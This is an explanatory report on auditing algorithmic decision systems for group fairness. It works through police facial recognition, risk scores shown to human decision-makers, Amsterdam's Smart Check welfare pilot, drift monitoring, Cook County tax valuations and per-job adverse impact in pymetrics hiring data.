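The Home Office has bought replacement software from Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), every correct match scored at least 3981 and every wrong one at most 3051. Any cut-off between those scores gave no errors for any group. Outside that range, differences between groups reappeared. At a cut-off of 2010, for example, the false-match rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for White women, though the differences by ethnicity and sex were not statistically significant.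 The test photographs were generally good, and the laboratory warns that scores can change with image quality. Police should therefore check that the scores of correct and wrong matches are also separated by a gap for the images they use.

Two tests can also disagree about whether a setting is fair. Computer Weekly reported that a Cambridge University study of the Corsight software used by Essex Police found it significantly more likely to identify Black participants correctly than others. The National Physical Laboratory found that, at a cut-off of 55, the software correctly identified 94% of Black men and 86% of White men, but it did not find the variation between groups significant. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) explains that the force paused its cameras, took advice on both studies and settled on 55. Its adviser thought lowering the cut-off to 51 would identify only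 1.7% more people, which was not necessarily worth the extra false alarms.

### Officers who check the matches

The laboratory tested only the software. In practice, a trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer then reviews the match, and police are supposed to look for other evidence before they act. The Home Office says these checks reduce the risk of investigating the wrong person, but its summary gives no figures for how often officers reject false matches in each group.

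Those figures matter because human review is another stage in the multiplication. At a cut-off of 0.80, the Cognitec software falsely matched about 99 in 1,000 searches for Black women and 1 in 1,000 for White women. If officers caught nine out of ten errors in both groups, about 10 false matches per 1,000 searches would remain for Black women and 0.1 for White women. About a tenth as many people would wrongly come under suspicion, but the rate for Black women would still be about 100 times the rate for White women. To close the gap, officers would have to be far better at spotting errors that involve Black women than errors that involve White women.

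Police inspectors found weaknesses in these checks in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, says that some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence, not evidence. Some made too few further enquiries, and in a few cases officers relied too heavily on the match. Staff had also uploaded images that were blurred or showed several faces. Wilding and Boffey found that, by November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, but no one knows how many people officers questioned by mistake.

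### What people do with risk scores

Experiments can measure how a score changes human decisions. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked online workers to predict whether US defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial, and showed a risk score to some of them. Workers who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score alone. Seeing it also led them to raise their risk estimates for Black defendants and lower them for White defendants.

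In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen added lending decisions and tried several ways of presenting the score. Some of these improved the predictions, but in every version participants could not tell how accurate they or the score had been, did not rely on the score more when it performed better, and responded to it in biased ways.

A score can also change how people weigh the factors in a decision. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) reports a further experiment with 2,140 people. Participants who saw a score gave more weight to risk when deciding whom to detain. A test of prediction accuracy would have missed this shift, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%.

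*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) studied a judge's real decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin, whereas the participants in the earlier experiments were not judges and their answers did not affect whether anyone went to jail. In a randomised trial, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores with a release recommendation, in some cases but not others. In the early data, the assessment had little overall effect on decisions. There were some signs that it led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men it rated as risky, widening the gap between the sexes. It had little effect on racial differences.

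Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) returned to the trial in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* The recommendations did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate. Following them automatically would generally have given worse results than leaving the decision to the judge, and would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often on non-white people than on white people. A test of the recommendations alone would therefore have found a racial disparity that the judge did not simply pass on.

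The online workers and the Wisconsin court responded differently to risk scores, which is a good reason to run such tests with the staff who will use the system. One court is not enough to show that judges in general resist biased advice.

### Separating the tool's effect from the reviewer's

Suppose the invented bank, with its strict cut-off, runs a similar trial. It randomly chooses which applications come with a score, and finds these approval rates:

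| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's recommendations alone | 45% | 30% | 0.67 |
| Officers without the score | 50% | 40% | 0.80 |
| Officers with the score | 46% | 34.5% | 0.75 |

The officers reduce the disparity in the model's recommendations, raising the ratio from 0.67 to 0.75. But the model makes the officers' own decisions less equal, lowering the ratio from 0.80 to 0.75. A bank that compares only the recommendations with the final decisions will see the officers' improvement and conclude that human review works. It can detect the model's effect on the officers only if some officers decide without the score.

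To make these comparisons, a tester needs a record of each case that includes:

- the person's group, relevant qualifications and the stages they reached, including people whom a search or filter left out
- the software version, the score, the cut-off and the recommendation
- any filters or keywords that staff chose
- who reviewed the case, and whether and when they saw the score
- the final decision and the reason for any override
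- what happened afterwards, where anyone can find out

The tester can then compare override rates by group, separately for each type of recommendation. If officers approve 10% of the applicants the system recommended rejecting in group A and 4% in group B, the overrides favour group A, even if both groups have the same total number of overrides. Differences between the applicants could still explain the pattern, so the record must include their qualifications.

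Logs alone cannot show what an officer would have decided without the score. Asking officers for a provisional decision before they see the score provides some evidence, but they may then stick to their first answer. Hiding the score on randomly chosen cases gives a fairer comparison, though officers may learn its patterns from the cases where they see it and apply them to the rest. Assigning whole teams to work with or without the score reduces that problem, but the bank then needs many more officers to distinguish the score's effect from ordinary differences between teams.

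## Live pilots and monitoring after launch

A test before launch covers only the cases and staff the tester had at the time. In live use the applicants change, staff get used to the software, and the organisation's decisions start to shape the records it learns from. To find out what happens then, an organisation can pilot the system on real cases for a limited time. It can also monitor the system by repeating the fairness measures for as long as the system runs.

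### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read welfare applications and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworkers' first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias.

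Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the city's aim as preventing debt more than catching fraudsters, because people who receive too much have to pay it back. The city expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. It also wanted to avoid repeating a national scandal. Over six years, the Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, of childcare benefit fraud, based partly on an algorithm's risk profiles.

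Smart Check used 15 variables, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to leave out proxies such as postcodes. It chose an explainable boosting machine, which essentially adds up a separate contribution from each variable, so that staff could see what raised a score. The system flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, and admitted that staff had needed subjective judgement to label them.

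Most of the published figures come from *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Data protection law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, so small differences in the figures mean little.

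### What counted as unfair

In this case a positive is a flag, so a false positive harms the applicant. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged ÷ all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged ÷ applicants with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
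| Wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures are worse for non-Dutch applicants, and the last is worse for Dutch ones. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is also more practical because it requires only the results for flagged applicants, whereas the false positive rate requires knowing how many unflagged applicants had nothing to investigate.

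The drawback is that the measure depends on the base rate, p, which here is the share of a group that warrants investigation:

false positive share = (1 − p) × false positive rate

The figures in the table imply a base rate of about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch false positive share to the Dutch level of 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have had a 34% chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant.

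### The first tests and the reweighting

The city tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff investigated the flagged applications again, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one. Men were also 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

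The city also measured the bias of its caseworkers, which few organisations do. They erred in the other direction, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often. Overall, the first model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Suppose the data contain 100 people with a Western nationality, 40 of whom warranted investigation, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of whom did. If nationality made no difference, 50 people in each group would have warranted investigation. In a common version of the technique, each of the 40 therefore counts as 1.25 cases (50 ÷ 40) and each of the 60 as 0.83 (50 ÷ 60). The two weights are swapped for people who did not warrant investigation. In the weighted data, both groups are equally likely to warrant investigation,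 so the model is less likely to treat details linked to nationality as warning signs.

In the city's tests, the correction made Dutch and non-Dutch applicants about equally likely to be wrongly flagged, and the model seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, as expected from the conflict between measures. Lighthouse Reports also found that the correction further disadvantaged full-time parents, who already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants. The city had not checked the results for parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that correcting for nationality might still leave a smaller group, such as women with a migration background, at a disadvantage.

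### The pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, but *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system in its Algorithm Register, dates it from April to July. One employee checked whether each flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision.

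| More likely to get a wrong flag | Caseworkers | First model, in tests | Reweighted model, in tests | Reweighted model, in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | About equal | Dutch |
| By sex | Women | Men, by 14% | City made no correction | Women, by 22% |

The model also failed at its main task. It led to more investigations, not fewer, and these were hardly more likely to find a problem than the ones caseworkers chose.

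The excess of flags has a likely explanation. More than half of the training cases warranted investigation, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people on benefits. Suppose that half of the training cases and 7% of live applications warrant investigation, and that nothing else differs. To adjust a score, convert it to odds and multiply by the live odds of 7 to 93:

(0.56 ÷ 0.44) × (0.07 ÷ 0.93) = 0.096, which is a probability of about 9%

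The model would send people to investigators on a 9% chance that something was wrong. The cut-off would have to be about 0.94 for a flag to mean a 56% chance. The city could have raised the cut-off, but Lighthouse Reports points out that a low one does not obviously explain why the bias changed direction.

Chance might explain part of the reversal. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women (22% more), the 95% range for the difference would be about −1 to +5 percentage points, so there might be no real gap. If the rates were instead 20% and 24.4%, the range would be about 0.3 to 8.5 points, which only just excludes zero. A few months of applications cannot establish a lasting bias against women or Dutch people, but they do show that the correction could not be relied on outside the tests.

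The investigators' judgement is another uncertainty, because they decided which flags counted as wrong. If they were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, fewer flags on those applicants would have counted as errors, and Dutch applicants would seem to be wrongly flagged more often. This might also be why the caseworkers and the pilot show the same pattern, but nobody has tested it.

The comparison with caseworkers is weak too. Pulitzer Center describes a design in which a person would review the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports states that the model replaced the caseworkers entirely. If so, the city could compare the model only with the caseworkers' earlier record.

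Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. He and others wanted about 12 more months of testing, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He later said he could not have justified continuing with an algorithm that had shown so much bias. The city estimates that it spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes it as treating groups more equally than the existing process and selecting cases better than staff.

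### Whether the pilot should have happened

Before the pilot began, some of the people Smart Check would have screened had told the city to stop. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. Its comments persuaded the city to use fewer variables and drop age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It argued that screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Smart Check also looked for errors, so the share of applications it was meant to find was larger. Members also thought the city was working on the wrong problem, when recipients were struggling with rising prices, constant paperwork and officials who distrusted them.

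Equal error rates would not have answered these objections. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) makes a similar argument about algorithms in general. Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Testing discrimination in practice*, now thinks that an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. He considers it a category error to ask whether an algorithm is fair in isolation, because fairness belongs to the whole institution that uses it. Even if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, it would still be an open question whether a court should jail people for crimes they might commit.

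Narayanan gives an example from Kentucky, where risk scores benefited white defendants more than black defendants. Within a county, both groups gained about equally. The difference arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban counties. Comparing the scores by race could not have revealed this. He therefore wants researchers to study how an organisation sets its goals, how much discretion staff have, and whether people can get an explanation and appeal. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Dutch human rights institute, likewise concludes that measures are never enough on their own. Her questions include how selection affects a person and whether an objection can correct a wrong decision in time.

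A right of appeal may do little to increase trust among the people affected, though. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, a hypothetical one raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly. An appeal can still correct a wrong decision for someone who does not trust the system.

Smart Check supports part of Narayanan's argument, because good test results did not predict what happened in use. But the evidence against the model was also statistical. The pilot counted real applicants whom the city was about to investigate for no reason, which is much closer to an outcome than a score on stored data. Narayanan himself accepts fairness measures as diagnostics and objects only to treating them as targets.

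The pilot's defenders can argue that it worked as intended. De Koning described the approach as scientific, with a real possibility of stopping, and the city did stop within months. Without the pilot, the city might have adopted a model that had passed its tests. This is a good argument for testing before full adoption, but a weaker one for testing on people who faced consequences. The city could have repeated its earlier trial by running the reweighted model on new applications without acting on the flags. That would probably have revealed both the excess flags and the reversal.

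When it stopped the pilot, the city also went back to relying on caseworkers whose decisions it had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, thinks the city avoided facing this choice. By June 2025, the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process.

### An alarm that adds up small gaps

A pilot ends after a few months, but a system may run for years. The simplest form of monitoring is to calculate the gap between groups every month and raise an alarm when it passes a limit. Narrow limits cause many false alarms, while wide ones miss a modest gap that never goes away. A cumulative-sum rule deals with this by adding up the excess over time:

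S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + d_t − 0.11)

In each period t, the monitor takes the gap in selection rates, d_t, subtracts 0.11, and adds the result to a running total, S, which starts at zero. It raises an alert when S_t exceeds 0.1. The 0.11 is the sum of a tolerated gap of 0.1, which is a research convention, and a margin of 0.01. If the gap stays at 0.13, S grows by 0.02 each period, reaching 0.10 in the fifth period and triggering the alert at 0.12 in the sixth. A gap that stays at 0.11 or below never triggers an alert.

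The rule also works when the gap goes up and down:

| Period | Gap | Gap − 0.11 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | +0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.16 | +0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.14 | +0.03 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.08 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.17 | +0.06 | 0.11 (alert) |

A monitor that judged each period separately against a limit of 0.2 would have missed this.

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested the rule on 21 combinations of a model and a data set. Each model had been adjusted to bring selection rates closer together, with mixed results across data sets. Narla then simulated a decline in which the gap in selection rates moved steadily back 60% of the way to its original size.

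- Nine models triggered an alert within two periods, because the adjustment had never brought their gap below 0.1.
- Five met the 0.1 limit at first and triggered an alert seven or eight periods into the decline.
- Seven never triggered an alert. In one of these, the gap grew from 0.01 to almost 0.13, but not for long enough.

All five successful detections came from the same law school records, and the simulation fixed the size of each decline in advance. The test therefore shows that the rule works as designed, but it does not show how often the rule would catch a real problem or raise a false alarm. Narla observed no drift in a live system.

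False alarms could be common with small groups. Suppose two groups each have 50 applicants a month and the same underlying approval rate of 50%. By chance alone, the gap between their approval rates will exceed 0.11 in about a quarter of months and be large enough to trigger an immediate alert in about 4%. Amazon SageMaker Clarify, a commercial tool that Narla describes, accounts for chance by calculating a margin of error for each period, but it does not add up small excesses.

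The choice of measure matters as much as the rule. With the test figures for Amsterdam's first model, the gap of about 18 points in flagging rates would have triggered an alert in the second period. The gap in the false positive share, the measure the city chose, was only 4 points and would never have triggered one. A limit of 0.1 is also too loose for rare outcomes. If a system flags 4% of one group and 10% of another, the gap is only 0.06, although the second group's rate is two and a half times as high. The rule also ignores the gap's direction, so it could miss a reversal like the one in Amsterdam. A monitor should record which group is worse off and use a limit that suits the decision.

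### When the market moves and the model does not

Fairness can also change while a system's output stays the same. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) studied home valuations for property tax in Cook County, Illinois. Owners pay tax in proportion to their home's assessed value, and the county reassesses each of its three areas only every three years.

Suppose the county values a cheap home at $120,000 when it would sell for $100,000, and an expensive one at $360,000 when it would sell for $400,000. The ratios of assessed value to price are 1.2 and 0.9, so the owner of the cheap home pays too much tax relative to the other owner. Prices then rise by 50% for the cheap home and 25% for the expensive one. The ratios fall to 0.8 and 0.72, and most of the unfairness disappears, although neither valuation has changed.

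The county had long used simple statistical models for each township, along with undocumented manual changes. Its new system used gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision rules, and much more detailed location data. The county introduced the system in Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023, so Liu could observe three rollouts by the same office.

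The main measure is the price slope, or how the assessment ratio changes as homes get more expensive. A slope of zero is fair. Chicago's slope was −0.43 in 2020, which means that a home that sold for twice as much as another had an assessment ratio about 26% lower. To estimate the reform's effect, Liu compared the change in an area's slope with the change over the same months in areas the new system had not yet reached. This removes trends that affected the whole county.

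| Area and year of reform | Effect on the price slope | Average valuation error, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 2021 | +0.216, about half of the original slope | 40.0%, then 28.0% |
| Northern suburbs, 2022 | No meaningful change | 17.1%, then 15.9% |
| Southern suburbs, 2023 | −0.01 | 26.7%, then about the same |

In Chicago, the assessment of a $200,000 home fell by about 19% relative to that of a $543,000 home, which could save the cheaper home's owner about $660 a year. Among homes of the same price, the link between assessments and the neighbourhood's share of minority residents also weakened, though this estimate is less certain. The northern suburbs had little to gain because their valuations were already fairly accurate.

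Valuations in the southern suburbs had been as unfair as those in Chicago, with a slope of −0.46 in 2017. By 2022, prices had nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of the suburbs' neighbourhoods but risen by only about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. This moved the slope to −0.38 while the 2017 valuations were still in force. The new system was then trained on prices from the boom. In 2023, prices stalled in the suburban neighbourhoods where they had risen fastest, so the system's valuations there were too high. In Chicago, prices in such neighbourhoods kept rising, and the same system's valuations were too low.

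An audit of the southern suburbs alone could have concluded that the new system did not improve fairness, while an audit of Chicago alone could have concluded that it did. Liu therefore argues for a new audit whenever prices in different market segments start to diverge. An annual audit, such as the one New York City requires for hiring software, can come too late or at an unrepresentative time. A lender could likewise repeat its tests when unemployment rises faster in one group than in another.

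The three reforms differed because in 2021 the county also adjusted the model's valuations towards recent sale prices, partly to prevent this kind of unfairness. It dropped that step in later years. Liu attributes the Chicago result to the whole package. The statistical evidence is moderate, since the comparison covers only three areas. Under the preferred method, if the reform had done nothing, the chance of seeing an effect this large in Chicago would be 3% or 8%, depending on the model. The change in the southern suburbs before the reform is easier to interpret, because the valuations were frozen and only prices moved.

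### Late results and new versions

Cook County can check its valuations whenever a home sells, but most organisations wait longer for outcomes. Suppose a bank makes three-year loans, and in January 2026 a steady gap of 0.13 opens between two groups' true positive rates. The January loans end in January 2029. If the bank applies the cumulative-sum rule to completed loans each month, the alert comes in June 2029, after almost three and a half years of unequal decisions. Even then, the bank has no repayment record for the people it refused. It can monitor selection rates immediately and missed payments within months, but these are only early signs, and a change in selection rates may reflect a change in who applies.

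The bank will probably have replaced the model by then, and an update can make a model more or less fair. Liu takes the term fairness drift from Davis and colleagues, who followed medical models for eleven years and found that updates meant to suit the whole population could narrow or widen the gaps between groups. Amsterdam's reweighting narrowed the gap for nationality but widened it for parents. It is safer to run a new version on live cases alongside the old one, without acting on the new version's output, and compare the two for every group the organisation can measure. The monitor should also restart with each version, or an alert may reflect the faults of a model that is no longer in use.

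### When decisions shape the next data set

When a system selects whom to check, it also determines which offences are found. Weerts warns that selectively checking one group leads to more recorded violations in that group, which gives a distorted and stigmatising picture of it.

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 welfare applicants, and 5% of applications in each group contain errors. A city checks 200 applications from group A and 100 from group B, chosen at random within each group, and finds 10 errors in group A and 5 in group B. If it divides the next 300 checks in proportion to the errors it found, it will again check 200 and 100. This imbalance can continue indefinitely, even though both groups have the same error rate. If the city gives group A more than this proportional share of checks, the imbalance will grow.

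Comparing errors per check avoids this problem, because the rate is 5% in both groups. But the comparison works only if the city chooses whom to check in the same way in both groups. If caseworkers investigate Dutch applicants on weaker grounds, fewer of those investigations will find anything, and a model trained on the results will rate Dutch applicants as less risky. This may have happened with the first Smart Check model, since Amsterdam's caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch people more often. Harsher judgements of non-Dutch applicants, or a real difference between the groups, would produce the same data.

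Feedback can also undo a fairness correction. The invented bank could expect about half the group B applicants it approved by lottery to default. Those defaults would damage the borrowers' credit records and might lower their scores in the next model. Liu cites earlier research that found a fixed fairness rule can harm the group it is meant to protect in this way.

To break the loop, an organisation has to check some people regardless of their score. If Amsterdam had investigated a random 5% of the 1,600 welfare applications in its pilot, it would have investigated 80 people. With fraud in about 3% of applications, it could have expected to find two or three cases, too few to compare groups, and would have investigated nearly everyone else needlessly. Checking only the paperwork of a larger sample would be less intrusive, but it would miss errors that only bank statements or a home visit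 can reveal.

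## Testing each job and employer separately

One vendor's software may screen applicants for hundreds of jobs at dozens of employers. A tester who pools all the results gets a large sample and a single impact ratio. But each person applies for particular jobs at particular employers, and the ratio for one job can be very different from the pooled ratio.

### How pooling hides or creates a disparity

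Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, half of them for warehouse jobs and half for finance jobs.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 200 of 500 (40%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Finance | 300 of 500 (60%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Pooled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 1 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, but the pooled ratio is perfect because the two disparities cancel out. Group B applicants are still selected at a lower rate for the finance job.

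Pooling can also create a disparity. Here two jobs select both groups at the same rate, but most of group A applies for the job that is easier to get:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 720 of 900 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 1 |
| Job 2 | 20 of 100 (20%) | 180 of 900 (20%) | 1 |
| Pooled | 740 of 1,000 (74%) | 260 of 1,000 (26%) | 0.35 |

The reason is that a pooled selection rate combines the employer's decisions with the applicants' choice of job:

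pooled selection rate = sum over all jobs of (share of the group's applications that go to the job × selection rate for that job)

In the first table, the groups apply to the same jobs but are selected at different rates, while in the second they apply to different jobs but the selection rates within each job are the same. The pooled ratio alone cannot show whether a disparity comes from the selection rates or from which jobs the groups apply to.

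The gap in the second table may still matter. Group B might apply for job 2 because an advertisement or a recruiter steered them there, much as Barcelona's job agency matched women to lower-paid vacancies. The fault would then lie in an earlier step, and changing the selection process for either job would not fix it.

A large disparity in one job can disappear among many fair ones, even when no opposite disparity cancels it out. If nine jobs each select 60% of both groups, and a tenth job of the same size selects 60% of group A and 20% of group B, the tenth job has a selection ratio of 0.33, but the pooled ratio for all ten jobs is 0.93.

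The US guidelines behind the four-fifths rule apply to each job separately. Their text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016) concerns the total selection process "for a job". The EEOC is close to withdrawing the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

### Four million applications to one vendor

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) tested a vendor's results separately for each job. The vendor, pymetrics, screens applicants with online games. The researchers obtained its records of 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Most employers were in North America, and about half had annual revenue above $5 billion. The jobs ranged from moving goods to analysing investments. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could ask the researchers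 to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

The screening worked as follows:

1. At least 50 of the employer's current staff in the role played the games, which measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism.
2. pymetrics trained a model to tell these employees' play apart from that of random people in its database.
3. Applicants played 12 or 16 games, 12 of which were the same for every position.
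4. The model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and the system recommended those above 0.5.

The system recommended an average of 58.2% of a position's applicants. Bommasani and colleagues treat the rest as rejected, because a position received 2,404 applications on average and recruiters were unlikely to review them all. But the researchers did not have the employers' final decisions, and some employers sorted applicants into more than two categories.

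The models received no names, résumés or information about applicants' race. Bana told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that she guessed behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures how much risk players will take by having them pop balloons, and a person living in poverty may be more cautious than one who has always had enough to eat. The models also learn from data on each employer's existing staff, who may not be diverse. The study has no causal evidence for either explanation.

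### What pooling had hidden

Across all positions combined, the system recommended 58.3% of applications from White people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The lowest impact ratio was 0.90, well above the four-fifths threshold. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reached a similar conclusion from figures averaged across positions. Averaging ratios can hide a low ratio in one position just as pooling applications can, since a position at 0.7 and one at 1.1 average 0.9.

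Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) |
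| Applications to those positions | 39,986 (25.87%) | 115,317 (14.74%) |
| People who applied to at least one of them | 36,921 (30.70%) | 105,118 (18.53%) |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most selected group | 11,513 | 29,320 |

News coverage often confuses two of these rows. HR Brew and the researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), both reported that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants applied to such positions. Those are the shares of applications, as HR Dive correctly reported. The shares of people are 31% and 19%. HR Brew and the Stanford HAI summary also describe the positions as discriminating, but adverse impact alone does not establish illegal discrimination.

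These disparities seem large, judging by the last row of the table. The 11,513 missing recommendations are 29% of Black applicants' applications to the affected positions, so the average gap with the most selected group was 29 percentage points. For Asian applicants, it was 25 points.

The missing recommendations also equal about 7.4% of all applications from Black applicants. Adding them would raise the pooled rate for Black applicants from 52.5% to about 60%, slightly above the rate for White applicants, so the 82 positions are enough to account for the whole pooled gap.

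Stanford HAI illustrates the result with a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects them for finance jobs, and Bana told Smith that this was roughly what the researchers found. The published figures compare each group only with the most selected one, so they do not show whether Black applicants had an advantage in some jobs. Even without such an advantage, pooling the affected positions with fairer ones could have hidden the disparity, as in the example with ten jobs. If Black applicants faced a gap of 29 points in the affected positions and had the same 60% chance as everyone else in the other positions, the pooled ratio would be about 0.87, which still passes.

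A tester might try grouping similar jobs as a compromise, but in this study that hid most of the problem too:

| Occupation | Average impact ratio, Black applicants | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 0.873 | 34 | 5 |
| Business and finance | 0.834 | 115 | 16 |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.809 | 48 | 8 |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.646 | 8 | 2 |
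| Legal | 0.821 | 11 | 2 |
| Sales | 0.937 | 64 | 2 |
| Office and administrative support | 0.828 | 41 | 3 |
| Other occupations | 0.843 | 26 | 0 |
| No occupation recorded | 0.838 | 425 | 44 |

Only architecture and engineering has an average below 0.8, and that average comes from eight positions. In computing, the average passes, although one position in six had adverse impact. More than half of all positions with adverse impact had no recorded occupation, so a tester who grouped jobs by occupation could not have assigned them to a group.

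Adverse impact by gender was much rarer, affecting women in 17 positions and men in one. But when the researchers combined race and gender, 44% of Black women's applications and 35% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against their group. Part of that increase comes from comparing more groups, which usually raises the highest selection rate and makes it easier for the other groups to fall below 80% of it.

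### Missing data and later results

About 60% of applicants had no race on record, partly because each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask for it. The researchers left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had reported their race. As a result, they tested fewer than half of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact against Black applicants. The 10.62% applies only to those positions.

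Bommasani and colleagues expect their results to understate the total adverse impact. They are probably right about the number of people affected, since full records would add both applicants and positions. But the percentages could rise or fall, because employers that collect data on race may take more care over fairness than others, and applicants who report their race may differ from those who don't.

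Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, and more than half gave none, so US law may not cover many of the positions. If a position attracted applicants from several countries, part of its racial gap could reflect differences between countries in how people play the games.

The results are also several years old, and Harver acquired pymetrics in August 2022. pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment* summarises a July 2025 audit of the same kind of assessment, based on applications from 2024. Black applicants had the highest selection rate, at 59.0%, compared with 57.1% for White and 53.9% for Asian applicants. The auditor, BABL AI, gave the system an overall pass.

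The order of the groups has therefore changed since the earlier period, and the older figures should not be used to describe the current product. But the 2025 audit pooled results from different models, as New York City's guidance appears to allow. The first worked example had a pooled ratio of 1 but failed in both jobs, so a pooled audit cannot show whether the disparities in individual positions have disappeared.

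pymetrics did test each model separately before launch. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe how it ran every model on a reference set of typically more than 10,000 earlier players, with equal numbers from each group. The company said it launched a model only if every impact ratio was at least 0.8, both when the model recommended the top half of players and when it recommended the top 30%. In an audit that pymetrics paid for, Wilson and colleagues confirmed in 2021 that its process did enforce this rule.

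Dozens of positions nevertheless had adverse impact in use. A likely reason is that applicants for a particular job differ from the reference set. To check for adverse impact on a job's applicants, a vendor therefore has to repeat the test on them, even if the model has already passed it.

### Rejected everywhere

Systemic rejection occurs when every organisation a person applies to rejects them. It becomes more likely when many employers use the same or similar algorithms, which researchers call an algorithmic monoculture. Kathleen Creel, a co-author of the study, said in comments quoted by Fortune (2026) that when a single vendor dominates, "their quirks or shortfalls can be present across that entire sector".

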